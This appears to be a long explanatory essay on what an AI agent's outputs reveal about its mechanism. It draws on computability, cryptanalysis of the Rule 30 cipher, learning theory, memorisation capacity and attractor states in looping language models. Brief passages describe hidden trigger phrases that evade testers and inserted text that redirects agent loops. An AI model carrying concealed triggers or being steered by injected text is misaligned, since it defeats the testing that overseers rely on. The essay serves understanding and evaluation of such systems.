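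The theorem covers any formal system whose proofs a computer can check and which proves no false statements about complexity. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system can prove, for some string x, that K(x) is greater than 20,000 bits.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length, stops at the first one that proves "K(x) is greater than 20,000" for some x, and prints that x.
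3. Most of this program is a proof checker. Assume that the whole program takes 10,000 bits, of which the number 20,000 takes about 15.
4. The program prints x, so K(x) is at most 10,000. This contradicts the proof that the program found, so no such proof exists.

The 10,000 bits are an assumption, but a longer checker or stronger axioms would only move the limit, not remove it. Doubling the threshold adds about one bit to the program, so a high enough threshold always exceeds the program's length. The counting argument shows that nearly every million-bit string has a complexity far above 20,000 bits, but the system cannot prove this for any specific string.

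Proof becomes possible again if we restrict the kind of program or its running time, because then someone can try every candidate. Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* describes running all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two colours. The search showed that eight of the functions they compute take on the order of 2n² steps for an n-digit input, whichever of these machines is used. The bound of 8,191 states for predicting Rule 30's centre column also applies to one type of machine. Such searches soon become impossible as programs get longer, since every extra bit doubles the number of candidates.

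### Pseudorandom generators and the attack on Rule 30

A practical observer might settle for a statistical test that usually tells a small program's output from coin tosses. A pseudorandom generator is a short deterministic program that defeats every such test with a reasonable running time. It stretches a seed of k random bits into a longer string. Let D be a test that answers 1 for "generated" and 0 for "random". The definition requires that, for every efficient D, the difference

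| Pr[D(generated string) = 1] − Pr[D(random string) = 1] |

be negligible, which means that as k grows it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such fraction.

Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to requiring that no efficient method can guess the next bit from the string so far noticeably better than a coin flip would. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the definition's breadth with a sorting program that makes random choices. If the program ran measurably slower with a generator's bits than with truly random ones, timing it would be an efficient test, and the generator would not meet the definition.

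If pseudorandom generators exist, an observer limited to efficient tests cannot tell from outputs alone whether random-looking behaviour comes from chance or from a small program. Nobody has proved that they exist, though cryptographers rely on the conjecture that they do. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, but a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ values.

Passing the usual statistical tests is much easier than passing every efficient test. In *Cryptography with Cellular Automata*, Wolfram (1985) proposed using Rule 30 as a cipher. The sender and receiver share a secret key, the starting row for a ring of N cells. They run the rule, record one cell's value at every step, and XOR these bits with the message. According to Wolfram Science, several people, including the physicist Richard Feynman, tried and failed to break the cipher in the 1980s.

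Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach broke it in 1991. Their attack assumes that the attacker knows part of the message as well as its encrypted form, and so can recover the column of cell values that the cipher used. Wolfram Science explains how the attacker then works sideways:

1. Guess the cells to the right of the watched cell in the starting row.
2. Run the rule on that side, with the known column as its boundary. This gives the column immediately to the right.
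3. Reconstruct the columns to the left from these two neighbouring columns, as in the argument behind Jen's theorem. This fills in the rest of the starting row.
4. Run the rule forwards from this candidate key and compare the result with the known column.

The attacker can get some cells wrong and still succeed, because when a cell is 1, its right neighbour doesn't affect its next value, so many different guesses in the first step lead to the same neighbouring column. Meier and Staffelbach, in *Analysis of Pseudo Random Sequences Generated by Cellular Automata*, reported that the attack succeeded on small computers with keys of 300 to 500 bits. Trying every 300-bit key would take more than 10⁹⁰ attempts. They concluded that a secure key would need about 1,000 bits, so the attack doesn't show that Rule 30 fails the formal definition of a pseudorandom generator as the ring grows.

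Every step of the attack uses Rule 30's formula. Someone who has the same bits without the formula sees only a column that passes the standard tests. An observer who suspects a particular mechanism can therefore learn far more from a record than one with no candidate in mind.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

An AI agent also answers questions, so an observer can choose what to ask it. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, analysed this situation in 1956. He imagined a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter presses buttons, watches the outputs and tries to work out what is inside.

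No finite experiment is enough on its own to identify a machine's mechanism. If the experimenter presses a thousand buttons, a different machine could count the presses, give the same results for all thousand and do something different on the next one. The thousand results therefore can't show which of the two machines produced them.

The rival needs extra states to count, however, so a known limit on the number of states excludes it. Moore showed that if two states of an n-state machine ever lead to different outputs, some sequence of at most n − 1 presses will reveal the difference. So for any two n-state machines that behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 presses will tell them apart. If the machine has two buttons, at most ten states and a way to reset it, the experimenter can try all 524,288 sequences of 19 presses and then predict all its later behaviour.

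The number of tests can still be enormous. A combination lock that opens after one particular sequence of ten digits needs only about eleven states, but someone who doesn't know the code may have to try ten billion sequences. Testers would face the same difficulty with an AI agent that behaved differently only after one particular phrase.

In the Wolfram Institute's survey of small Turing machines, several two-state machines give the same output for every input up to 26, but for input 27 one of them gives 24 and the others give 0. Among two-state machines that always halt, no pair first differs at a later input. If an experimenter knows that a sealed machine belongs to this group, its outputs for the first 27 inputs therefore determine all its later outputs.

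An agent's outputs may not be enough to establish how it works. The 2,017 machines that always halt compute 189 different functions, 105 of which are each computed by only one machine. But 299 machines all return their input unchanged. Some stop at once, while others run through a long binary count before restoring the original input. The slowest take 4,093 steps on some ten-digit inputs. Timing would distinguish these mechanisms, since their outputs are identical.

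### Learning from examples and from questions

An observer who reads logs of an agent's behaviour sees only the cases that happened to come up. Learning theory shows how much harder it can be to infer a mechanism from such cases than from inputs the observer chooses. Its usual test case is the deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a word one letter at a time and then accepts or rejects it.

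Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that an efficient method for learning every finite automaton from random examples, each labelled "accept" or "reject", would break RSA, a widely used encryption system. Learning here means finding, with high probability, a way to predict the labels of nearly all further examples from the same source. The result holds even if the method only has to do slightly better than guessing and can express its predictions in any form that a computer can evaluate quickly.

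They explain the connection through an eavesdropper called Eve. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret can decrypt it. Eve can encrypt as many messages of her choice as she likes and pair each result with its original, which gives her examples of decryption. If she could learn efficiently from examples, she could decrypt other people's messages. Decryption also has a small mechanism, since the owner performs it quickly with the secret. Eve's difficulty is finding that mechanism from its inputs and outputs.

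The theorem assumes that no ordinary computer can break RSA efficiently. Pitt and Warmuth reached a related conclusion by assuming that P ≠ NP. They showed that no efficient method can guarantee finding an automaton that fits a given set of examples and is close to the smallest possible size. The automaton it finds may be larger than any fixed power of the minimum size. An observer who finds only a large automaton that fits the data therefore can't conclude that no small one exists.

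Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that finite automata become learnable if the learner can ask two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the machine accepts a particular word. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a word on which it is wrong. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through a machine that accepts a word of a's and b's if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4:

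1. The learner starts with one state and proposes an automaton that rejects everything. The teacher replies that the machine accepts bbb.
2. By testing parts of this counterexample, the learner discovers that the empty word and b must lead to different states, because adding bb produces an accepted word only after b.
3. The learner proposes a two-state automaton, which also rejects everything, and receives the same counterexample. This time it discovers a third state, reached by bb.
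4. Further membership queries show that bbb behaves unlike all three earlier words, so the learner adds a fourth state. The teacher confirms the resulting automaton.

The answers that separate the states are:

| Word so far | Accepted as it stands | Accepted after adding b | Accepted after adding bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | No | No |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| bb | No | Yes | No |
| bbb | Yes | No | No |

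No two rows are the same, so the four words must leave the machine in four different states. The outputs therefore prove that a deterministic machine needs at least four states to give these answers. This lower bound does not conflict with Chaitin's theorem, which is about program length, not the number of states. A counter that goes up to a million needs a million states, or about 20 bits of memory, but its program can be one line long.

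For a machine with m states and an alphabet of k letters, the method needs at most m equivalence queries and about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries, where n is the length of the counterexamples. A machine with a thousand states and two letters therefore takes about three million queries. Fisman reports in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that the algorithm has many applications, including the design and verification of systems, where larger machines remain a challenge.

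Nobody can answer equivalence queries about a sealed AI agent, but a tester can use random cases instead. If a proposed model of the agent predicts 3,000 random cases correctly, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand cases of the same kind. Random cases would almost certainly miss the code of a combination lock, however. Choosing the questions does not help with every machine either. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed that, if pseudorandom generators exist, small programs with a secret key can compute functions that stay unpredictable even when the questioner picks every input.

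### A machine that looks up every answer

A large but simple mechanism can produce elaborate behaviour, which an observer may mistake for the result of an elaborate process. In the classic example, from 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a typed conversation of fixed length, such as an hour, in which a judge tries to find out whether the other party is intelligent. The machine's programmers list every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line.

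The machine would pass the test, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that it was no more intelligent than a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. He used the example to argue against defining intelligence as the ability to give sensible answers.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge typed only 100 words and had only ten sensible choices for each, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, since a definition has to cover every possible case. But the limit on size matters for judging real agents, as much as it did in Moore's experiments. A model that fits into 470 gigabytes cannot contain a complete list, so sensible replies throughout a long, unscripted conversation rule out pure look-up, though not a large stock of remembered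 phrases with simple rules for combining them.

An AI agent could pass a short, predictable test purely by looking up stored answers. The Wolfram Institute notes that a big enough Turing machine can hold a table of answers for any number of cases, so it is pointless to ask how difficult those cases are to compute. A language model can easily memorise a fixed set of 500 published exam questions.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, apply this kind of reasoning to goals and choices. They point out that simulated agents that try to keep as many paths open as possible can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, although something quite different drives them. They therefore propose a condition on the mechanism, which is that a system has agency only if its own activity changes how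 it transforms its inputs. Neither a fixed reaction nor a fixed rule with memory meets this condition.

Outputs can't show whether a system's rule is fixed or changes. A system with a fixed rule can do anything that one with a changing rule can, if it stores the changing part in memory. Langton's ant never alters its rule, but the marks it leaves on the grid alter how it moves later. To tell the difference, an observer would need to look inside the system and decide which parts count as the rule and which as the memory.

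### Facts that have to be stored

Some outputs prove something substantial about the mechanism. Suppose an examiner uses ten coin tosses to assign each of a million names a code between 1 and 1,024. An agent sees the list during training and later gives every code correctly, with no tools and no access to the list.

Let B be the number of bits that the agent can retain from the list. Everything else about it was fixed before the coin tosses, so it can produce at most 2ᴮ different answer sheets. The examiner's tosses could have produced 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ equally likely lists. The chance that the agent is able to reproduce the actual list is therefore at most

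2ᴮ / 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

If B is at least 100 bits short of ten million, this chance is below one in 10³⁰, so the agent must have stored about ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

The argument also works for imperfect scores. If the agent gets 60 per cent of the codes right, it must have stored at least about

0.6 log₂(0.6 × 1,024) + 0.4 log₂(0.4 × 1,024/1,023) ≈ 5

bits per name, or five million in total. This is less than 60 per cent of ten million because the answer sheet doesn't show which answers are right. The examiner doesn't have to ask about every name either. A random sample of 1,000 estimates the overall score to within about three percentage points, provided the agent can't know the sample in advance.

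This doesn't break the limit Chaitin proved, because the examiner knows how the codes arose and the conclusion is overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. The same score would prove little if a short program could generate the codes. An agent that recites a million digits of pi may be calculating them, and one that recites the output of a pseudorandom generator may have stored only the seed. The examiner can't rule this out by inspecting the codes and has to know where they came from.

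We can use measurements of how much a network can store to convert these bits into a rough network size. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on strings of 64 random tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of randomness and no pattern to learn. If we can use a trained model's predictions to encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised.

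As the researchers added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters (learned numbers, including its weights), it reached about 25 million bits, the content of some 35,700 strings. Across the models, the saving was about 3.6 bits per parameter, although each parameter occupied 16 bits. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

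The figure differs in other set-ups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for a family of networks trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter in one case for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for ten million bits |
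|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a 16-bit parameter | 16 | 0.6 million |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 2.8 million |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | 2.00 | 5 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 12.8 million |

Only the first row gives a strict minimum. The other three describe what particular training runs achieved, and better training might let a model store more, so Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on capacity. Dividing by that figure gives a reasonable estimate of an agent's size, but doesn't rule out that a smaller agent could have done the same.

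Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates the unpublished sizes of commercial models from how well they recall facts. The test has 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure, such as the founding year of a minor institution. Li left out questions whose answers a model could work out by rule. Across 93 models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. From GPT-5.5's score, Li estimates that the OpenAI model has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

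These estimates depend much more on the comparison with known models than on the storage argument. Li estimates that a founding year contains about nine bits, so 1,400 such facts contain fewer than 13,000 bits. A network with about 6,300 parameters could store them at two bits per parameter. The larger figures follow only if the questions are a fair sample of everything the model knows and commercial models store facts about as densely as the 93 others.

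A missing answer is also much weaker evidence than a correct one. Li's method gives estimates of about 892 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later models declining to answer more often, and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

An agent's skill at a task such as repairing a program is a poor guide to its size, and factual recall is a much better one. Li cites a finding that the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halves about every three and a half months. If factual recall had followed that trend, scores on Li's test would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a fixed size. Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2026, the measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training can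 apparently fit the same skill into a smaller network, but it has not done the same for unrelated facts.

### How far evidence should shift the odds

Most questions about an agent's mechanism have no proof either way, so an observer has to weigh probabilities. Bayes' rule states how:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under one explanation / chance under the other)

An observer wants to know whether an agent compares possible plans before it acts or matches each request to routines it learned in training. The numbers here are made up to illustrate the rule. The observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of planning, a probability of 20 per cent, and then sees long, varied, complex behaviour. A planner would produce such behaviour with a probability of 95 per cent, and a stock of routines would produce it with a probability of 80 per cent. Because the behaviour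 is only 1.19 times as likely to come from a planner, the probability of planning rises only to 23 per cent.

Complex output would be much stronger evidence against a simple mechanism if simple mechanisms rarely produced it. In some families of rules, complex behaviour is extremely rare. But developers select agents for useful behaviour, which makes complex output likely whatever the mechanism.

Next the observer invents ten tasks that the agent can't have seen. A planner would have an 80 per cent chance of passing each one, and a stock of routines would have a 20 per cent chance. If the agent passes eight, the likelihood ratio in favour of a planner is 4⁸ for the passes times (1/4)² for the failures, or 4,096.

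| Evidence | Ratio | Probability of planning |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 20% |
| Complex behaviour | 1.19 | 23% |
| Complex behaviour, then eight passes on ten independent new tasks | 4,096 | 99.9% |
| The same, but one trick decides the result on all the tasks | About 4 | 54% |
| The same, but similar tasks were in the training data, so routines pass 70% | 1.3 | 28% |

The agent could give identical answers in the last three rows, but the rows differ in how likely a mechanism without planning would be to produce them. The observer can lower that likelihood by choosing varied tasks after the agent's training has finished. Collecting more of the agent's ordinary output helps much less, because we would expect that output whether or not the agent plans.

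### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British animal psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. This rule of thumb is known as Morgan's canon. Applied to AI agents, it would favour learned routines over planning, and planning over anything more sophisticated.

Taken literally, the canon is too strict, because a look-up table could account for any finite record of behaviour and so no behaviour would ever justify the higher explanation. "Lower" is also ambiguous. Block's machine is lower in the sense that it has almost no psychology, but it needs more storage than the universe could provide. If "lower" means simpler, and simplicity means a short description, a program that plans may be far simpler than a table of everything it would say.

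Bayes' rule can accommodate a more moderate version, in which the canon sets the starting odds. If a wary observer starts with odds of a million to one against planning, then with the same made-up figures, complex behaviour and eight passes on ten new tasks raise the probability of planning to only about half a per cent. A second batch of ten independent tasks with the same result raises it to 95 per cent. A cautious observer needs more tests than a credulous one, but both can reach the same conclusion unless the cautious one started by treating planning as impossible.

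Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty in question. Evidence of how a behaviour developed can support the lower explanation. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched Tony push its head through the railings in one place after another until the latch happened to lift, and then repeat the trick with fewer and fewer false starts. A passer-by who saw only the finished trick would have had no sign of this history, and might have supposed that the dog understood latches.

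## Language models fed their own or each other's output

Morgan could explain the terrier's trick because he had watched it develop. An observer can similarly watch a language model's behaviour develop by feeding each output back in as the next input and recording every step. An agent loop also feeds outputs back in, but it adds results from tools.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, treat such a loop as a dynamical system, which is a set of states with a rule for moving from one to the next. The state is a text T, the rule P is a call to the model with a fixed instruction, and

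Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ)

Repeating the call can lead to several kinds of behaviour:

- At a fixed point, the model returns the text unchanged.
- In a cycle, the same texts come round in the same order, such as A, B, A, B.
- In chaos, the texts never settle, and changing one word at the start eventually leads to completely different texts.

A fixed point or cycle is an attractor if the loop settles into it from many starting texts.

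If the model always takes the most probable token and the texts have a maximum length, the loop must eventually repeat, as Rule 30 does on a ring. That repeat could take longer than anyone could wait, so this doesn't explain why real loops start to repeat within a few rounds.

When the model samples its tokens, the same text can lead to many different ones, so the exact definitions no longer apply. Researchers then ask whether the texts stay similar to one another, and the answer can depend on how they measure similarity.

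### Paraphrases that alternate between two wordings

Wang and colleagues had eight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the results, and so on for 15 rounds. Four models did the same with 400 Chinese sentences. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the researchers kept the most probable one.

The sequences soon began to alternate between two wordings. In a sentence about the US Senate filibuster, GPT-4o-mini wrote "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

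The researchers measured this with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled from 0 to 1. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance between texts two rounds apart. For English it was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so distinguishing a cycle from a fixed point also requires the distances between neighbouring rounds. In a test with a more elaborate prompt, texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, whereas a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68.

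Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle partly to the fact that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a paraphrase of A, A is a paraphrase of B. A model that always writes the most probable wording that differs from its input will therefore alternate between the two most probable wordings. If it must also avoid the wording before its input, it needs a third wording, and the researchers found a three-step cycle when they also gave the model the previous text. Other reversible tasks produced two-step cycles too, with scores of 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.65 for making informal text formal.

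They then tried to break the cycle.

| Change | Periodicity without it | Periodicity with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words, 5% each round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words, 5% each round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The cycle also persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each round, and when they alternated between four different models. Higher temperatures made the wording vary more, but the two-step pattern remained until the output became nonsense. Keeping a random candidate instead of the most probable one weakened the cycle, so the original selection step accounts for some of its strength.

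The alternation therefore reveals little about any particular network. A one-line rule, "write the most probable wording that differs from the last one", explains the alternation. Applying the rule still requires a large network to work out which wording is most probable.

### How the instruction affects the loop

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) sorts loops into three regimes. Contractive loops settle in one region of meaning, oscillatory loops move between a few regions, and exploratory loops keep wandering. Tacheny compared the meanings of texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

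The experiment ran an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 50 steps, starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning. The other was to summarise the text and then negate the main idea "in an abstract way".

| | Rewriting | Summarising and negating |
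|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Lasting clusters of similar texts | One to five, depending on the threshold | None |
| Regime | Contractive | Exploratory |

This loop may have wandered because summarising and abstracting discard detail that the model can't recover on the next step. Plain negation is reversible, so one might expect it to produce a two-step cycle instead.

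Tacheny's experiment shows that changing the instruction can change the regime. Tacheny concludes that the instruction, rather than the model, determines the regime, but an experiment with one model and one starting sentence can't show that the model makes no difference.

Tacheny's rewriting loop settled, while the similar loops that Wang and colleagues studied alternated. The same loop could fit both descriptions. If it switches between two wordings with the same meaning, it is in a cycle if we compare the letters but at a fixed point if we compare the meanings. The behaviour of Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata likewise depended on which details the observer kept.

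### How much apparent switching is chance

A settled loop may still be easy to dislodge. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini in 30-step loops and inserted a passage of text partway through. Each run had a twin that started from the same prompt but received no insertion. Kaplanski clustered the final texts by their embeddings and checked whether each run and its twin ended in the same cluster. In the main experiments, the loop added each output to a growing transcript, and the model saw only the last 12,000 characters.

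When the inserted text looked like part of the conversation, about 40 tokens, or two sentences, were enough for half the runs to finish in a different cluster from their twins. With longer insertions the rate levelled off at about 67 per cent. But even without an insertion, twins finished in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time because the sampler had drawn different tokens. The insertion therefore added at most about 32 percentage points, and roughly half of the apparent switching was due to chance.

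Only about 16 per cent of runs moved to a new cluster after the insertion and were still there at the end, largely because the inserted text soon passed out of the 12,000 characters that the model was given. When the model was given the whole transcript, this share rose to about half with insertions of 1,500 tokens. It fell to about a third at 2,000 tokens, but most of that dip disappeared when Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps.

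Loops that replace the old text at each step, as in the paraphrasing experiments, nearly all switched. This made them look far more fragile, but they switched only because the inserted text became the next state. When Kaplanski showed the model the insertion but kept the model's own output as the state, the switching rate fell to between 12 and 32 per cent.

Kaplanski tested models from only one company, so the exact rates may differ for other companies' models. But any agent that samples its tokens needs a twin for comparison. If an agent reads a web page and then changes course, you can't tell from one log whether the page was responsible, because the agent might have changed course anyway.

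### Debates between models

In a conversation, each model's reply becomes part of the other's input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The pairs were either two copies of the same model (self-play) or two different models (mixed play). The researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the topic would not dominate comparisons between replies.

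The self-play debates started in a shared region and then moved apart, with each model heading for a region of its own. To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping calculated for each model

average squared distance from its endings to those of the nearest other model / average squared distance from its endings to their own centre

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign of separation, even though the score can't be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first set, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Dividing by the spread of the first set therefore gives 1 plus a number that is never negative.

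Two models with identical sets of endings would score 2. If both sets consist of the points 0 and 2 on a line, for instance, each has a spread of 1, and the average squared distance between them is 2. Four of the eight models in the table score below 2. The scores alone therefore don't establish that the regions are separate, and the case rests on the plotted paths and three controls:

- **Roles.** The models still moved apart when both sides were neutral "discussants", so the opposing roles did not cause the separation.
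- **Random seeds.** Selected debates, run three times with different seeds, finished in comparable regions. This makes a sampling accident unlikely for those models.
- **Embedding.** A different embedding showed a similar pattern, so it was not a quirk of the network that produced the first one.

The controls don't show whether the debates would have moved on after 20 turns, or what distinguishes the regions. To compare the regions, Ko and Geiping had another language model rate the replies from 0 to 1 for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, averaging 0.331 against 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 had the highest rate of rebuttal and the lowest rate of agreement.

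In mixed play, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than their self-play endings. The figure was 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner, on a scale where 0 means it finished at its own self-play ending and 1 means it finished at its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Every model paired with Haiku moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it.

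Some of this pull may be due to chance. If a model's self-play ending happens to be unusually far from its partner's, a second run will probably end nearer, whether or not the partner has any influence. This inflates the measured pull, especially for models whose endings vary a lot from run to run. The trait ratings are separate evidence of influence, because models commented on the conversation more when their partner was Claude Haiku than in self-play.

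### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known pattern of this kind appeared in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic ran these conversations for the model's system card, a report published with its release in May 2025, and gave the copies prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and later turned to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages.

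Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not intentionally trained the model to produce it.

The pattern depended on the set-up. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and the thanks but before the spiritual phase. In automated safety tests, where the model had a particular task or role, about 13 per cent of conversations reached the spiritual phase within 50 turns, including one that had begun with plans for a criminal network on the dark web.

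### A small bias, multiplied

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander suggests that training may have given Claude a slight leaning towards spiritual themes, too weak to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics. When two copies talk, each reply would lean a little further than the message before it. Alexander compares this to having ChatGPT copy a picture hundreds of times, which turned the people in it into grotesque racial caricatures because each copy changed the picture slightly in the same direction.

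A toy model shows how quickly this could happen. Let p be the share of a message devoted to the theme, so that its odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose that each turn multiplies the odds by a fixed factor k. After n turns,

odds = starting odds × kⁿ

This is the multiplicative weights method with two actions, the theme and everything else. If the theme starts at 1 per cent, its odds are 1 to 99 and must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801 to reach 99 per cent. With k = 1.3, this takes log 9,801 / log 1.3, or about 35 turns.

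| Turn | Share of the theme when k = 1.3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 6% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 30 | 96% |
| 35 | 99% |

In the toy model, the bias is too small for anyone to notice in ordinary use. If the theme came up in 1 per cent of replies and the bias raised this to 1.3 per cent, a tester would need about 20,000 replies of each kind to detect the difference reliably. The model also fits the early endings, since the theme has reached only 6 per cent by turn 7. The starting share matters fairly little, because a theme that starts at 0.1 per cent needs only about nine more turns. The factor k matters much more, since the same rise takes 96 turns when k is 1.1, and the theme dies out when k is below 1.

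The fit is weak evidence, however, because k = 1.3 was chosen to give a plausible timescale. The safety tests show that k can't be the same in every setting. At 1.3, nearly every conversation would have reached the state within 50 turns, but only about 13 per cent did. Having a task must usually hold the theme back. A direct test would give the model transcripts containing different amounts of the theme and measure how much of it appears in the next reply.

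In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic calls Alexander's account "about right". One of the interviewers objects that a self-reinforcing process should become more and more manic, whereas these conversations end in near silence. Bowman's colleague Kyle Fish agrees that the conversations go through distinct phases, and is surprised that this theme prevails so consistently.

A toy model with several themes could produce phases if each theme had its own factor. A common theme with a small factor would lead at first, and a rare one with a larger factor would overtake it later. But someone who chose the starting shares and factors after seeing the conversations could reproduce many different sequences of phases, so a good fit would be weak evidence for the model.

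The toy model also can't explain why different models finish in different places. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models talk to itself five times, for 60 messages each time. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual phases in the first half and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly did not. Some models from other companies therefore show the pattern, and not all of Anthropic's do.

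Other models behave differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic for several Claude models. It was consciousness for Sonnet 4, the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 and uncertainty for Mythos Preview. The Haiku result matches what Ko and Geiping found in their debates. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a post from the MATS research training programme, two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. When the instructions explicitly forbade this, the copies still produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22.

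A model may end up on a topic without having a preference for it. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* points out that small local habits could lead it there, much as someone may finish a bowl of crisps without wanting to be that full. The starting material also matters. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) describes a cluster of sensual end states in DeepSeek V3, where about a fifth of the input conversations were close to pornographic.

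The MATS post proposes, as an alternative to the amplification account, that a long self-conversation is so unlike the model's training conversations that the model reverts to behaving like a base model, a network trained only to continue text. The post compares versions of OLMo, an open model, saved at different points in its training. At one point during training on example answers, every conversation locked into an exact two-step loop of stock phrases. After later training on people's preferences, the conversations ranged from programming tutorials to fantasy fiction. Late in reinforcement learning, four out of five ended in meditative fragments such as "I listen. I wait. I am." With only five conversations per version, the differences are rough, but the self-conversation setup was the same for every version, so they must come largely from changes that training made to the weights.

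## Groups of language-model agents and the small rules that fit them

When two copies of a model talk to each other, the state of the loop is the whole transcript. In some larger groups, a single number describes the state, because the agents only choose between two options and nothing changes except how many have chosen each one. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the behaviour of such groups with short formulas instead of running the networks.

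De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents, all copies of the same model. Each agent started with one of two opinions, and the group then repeated three steps:

1. The program picks one agent at random.
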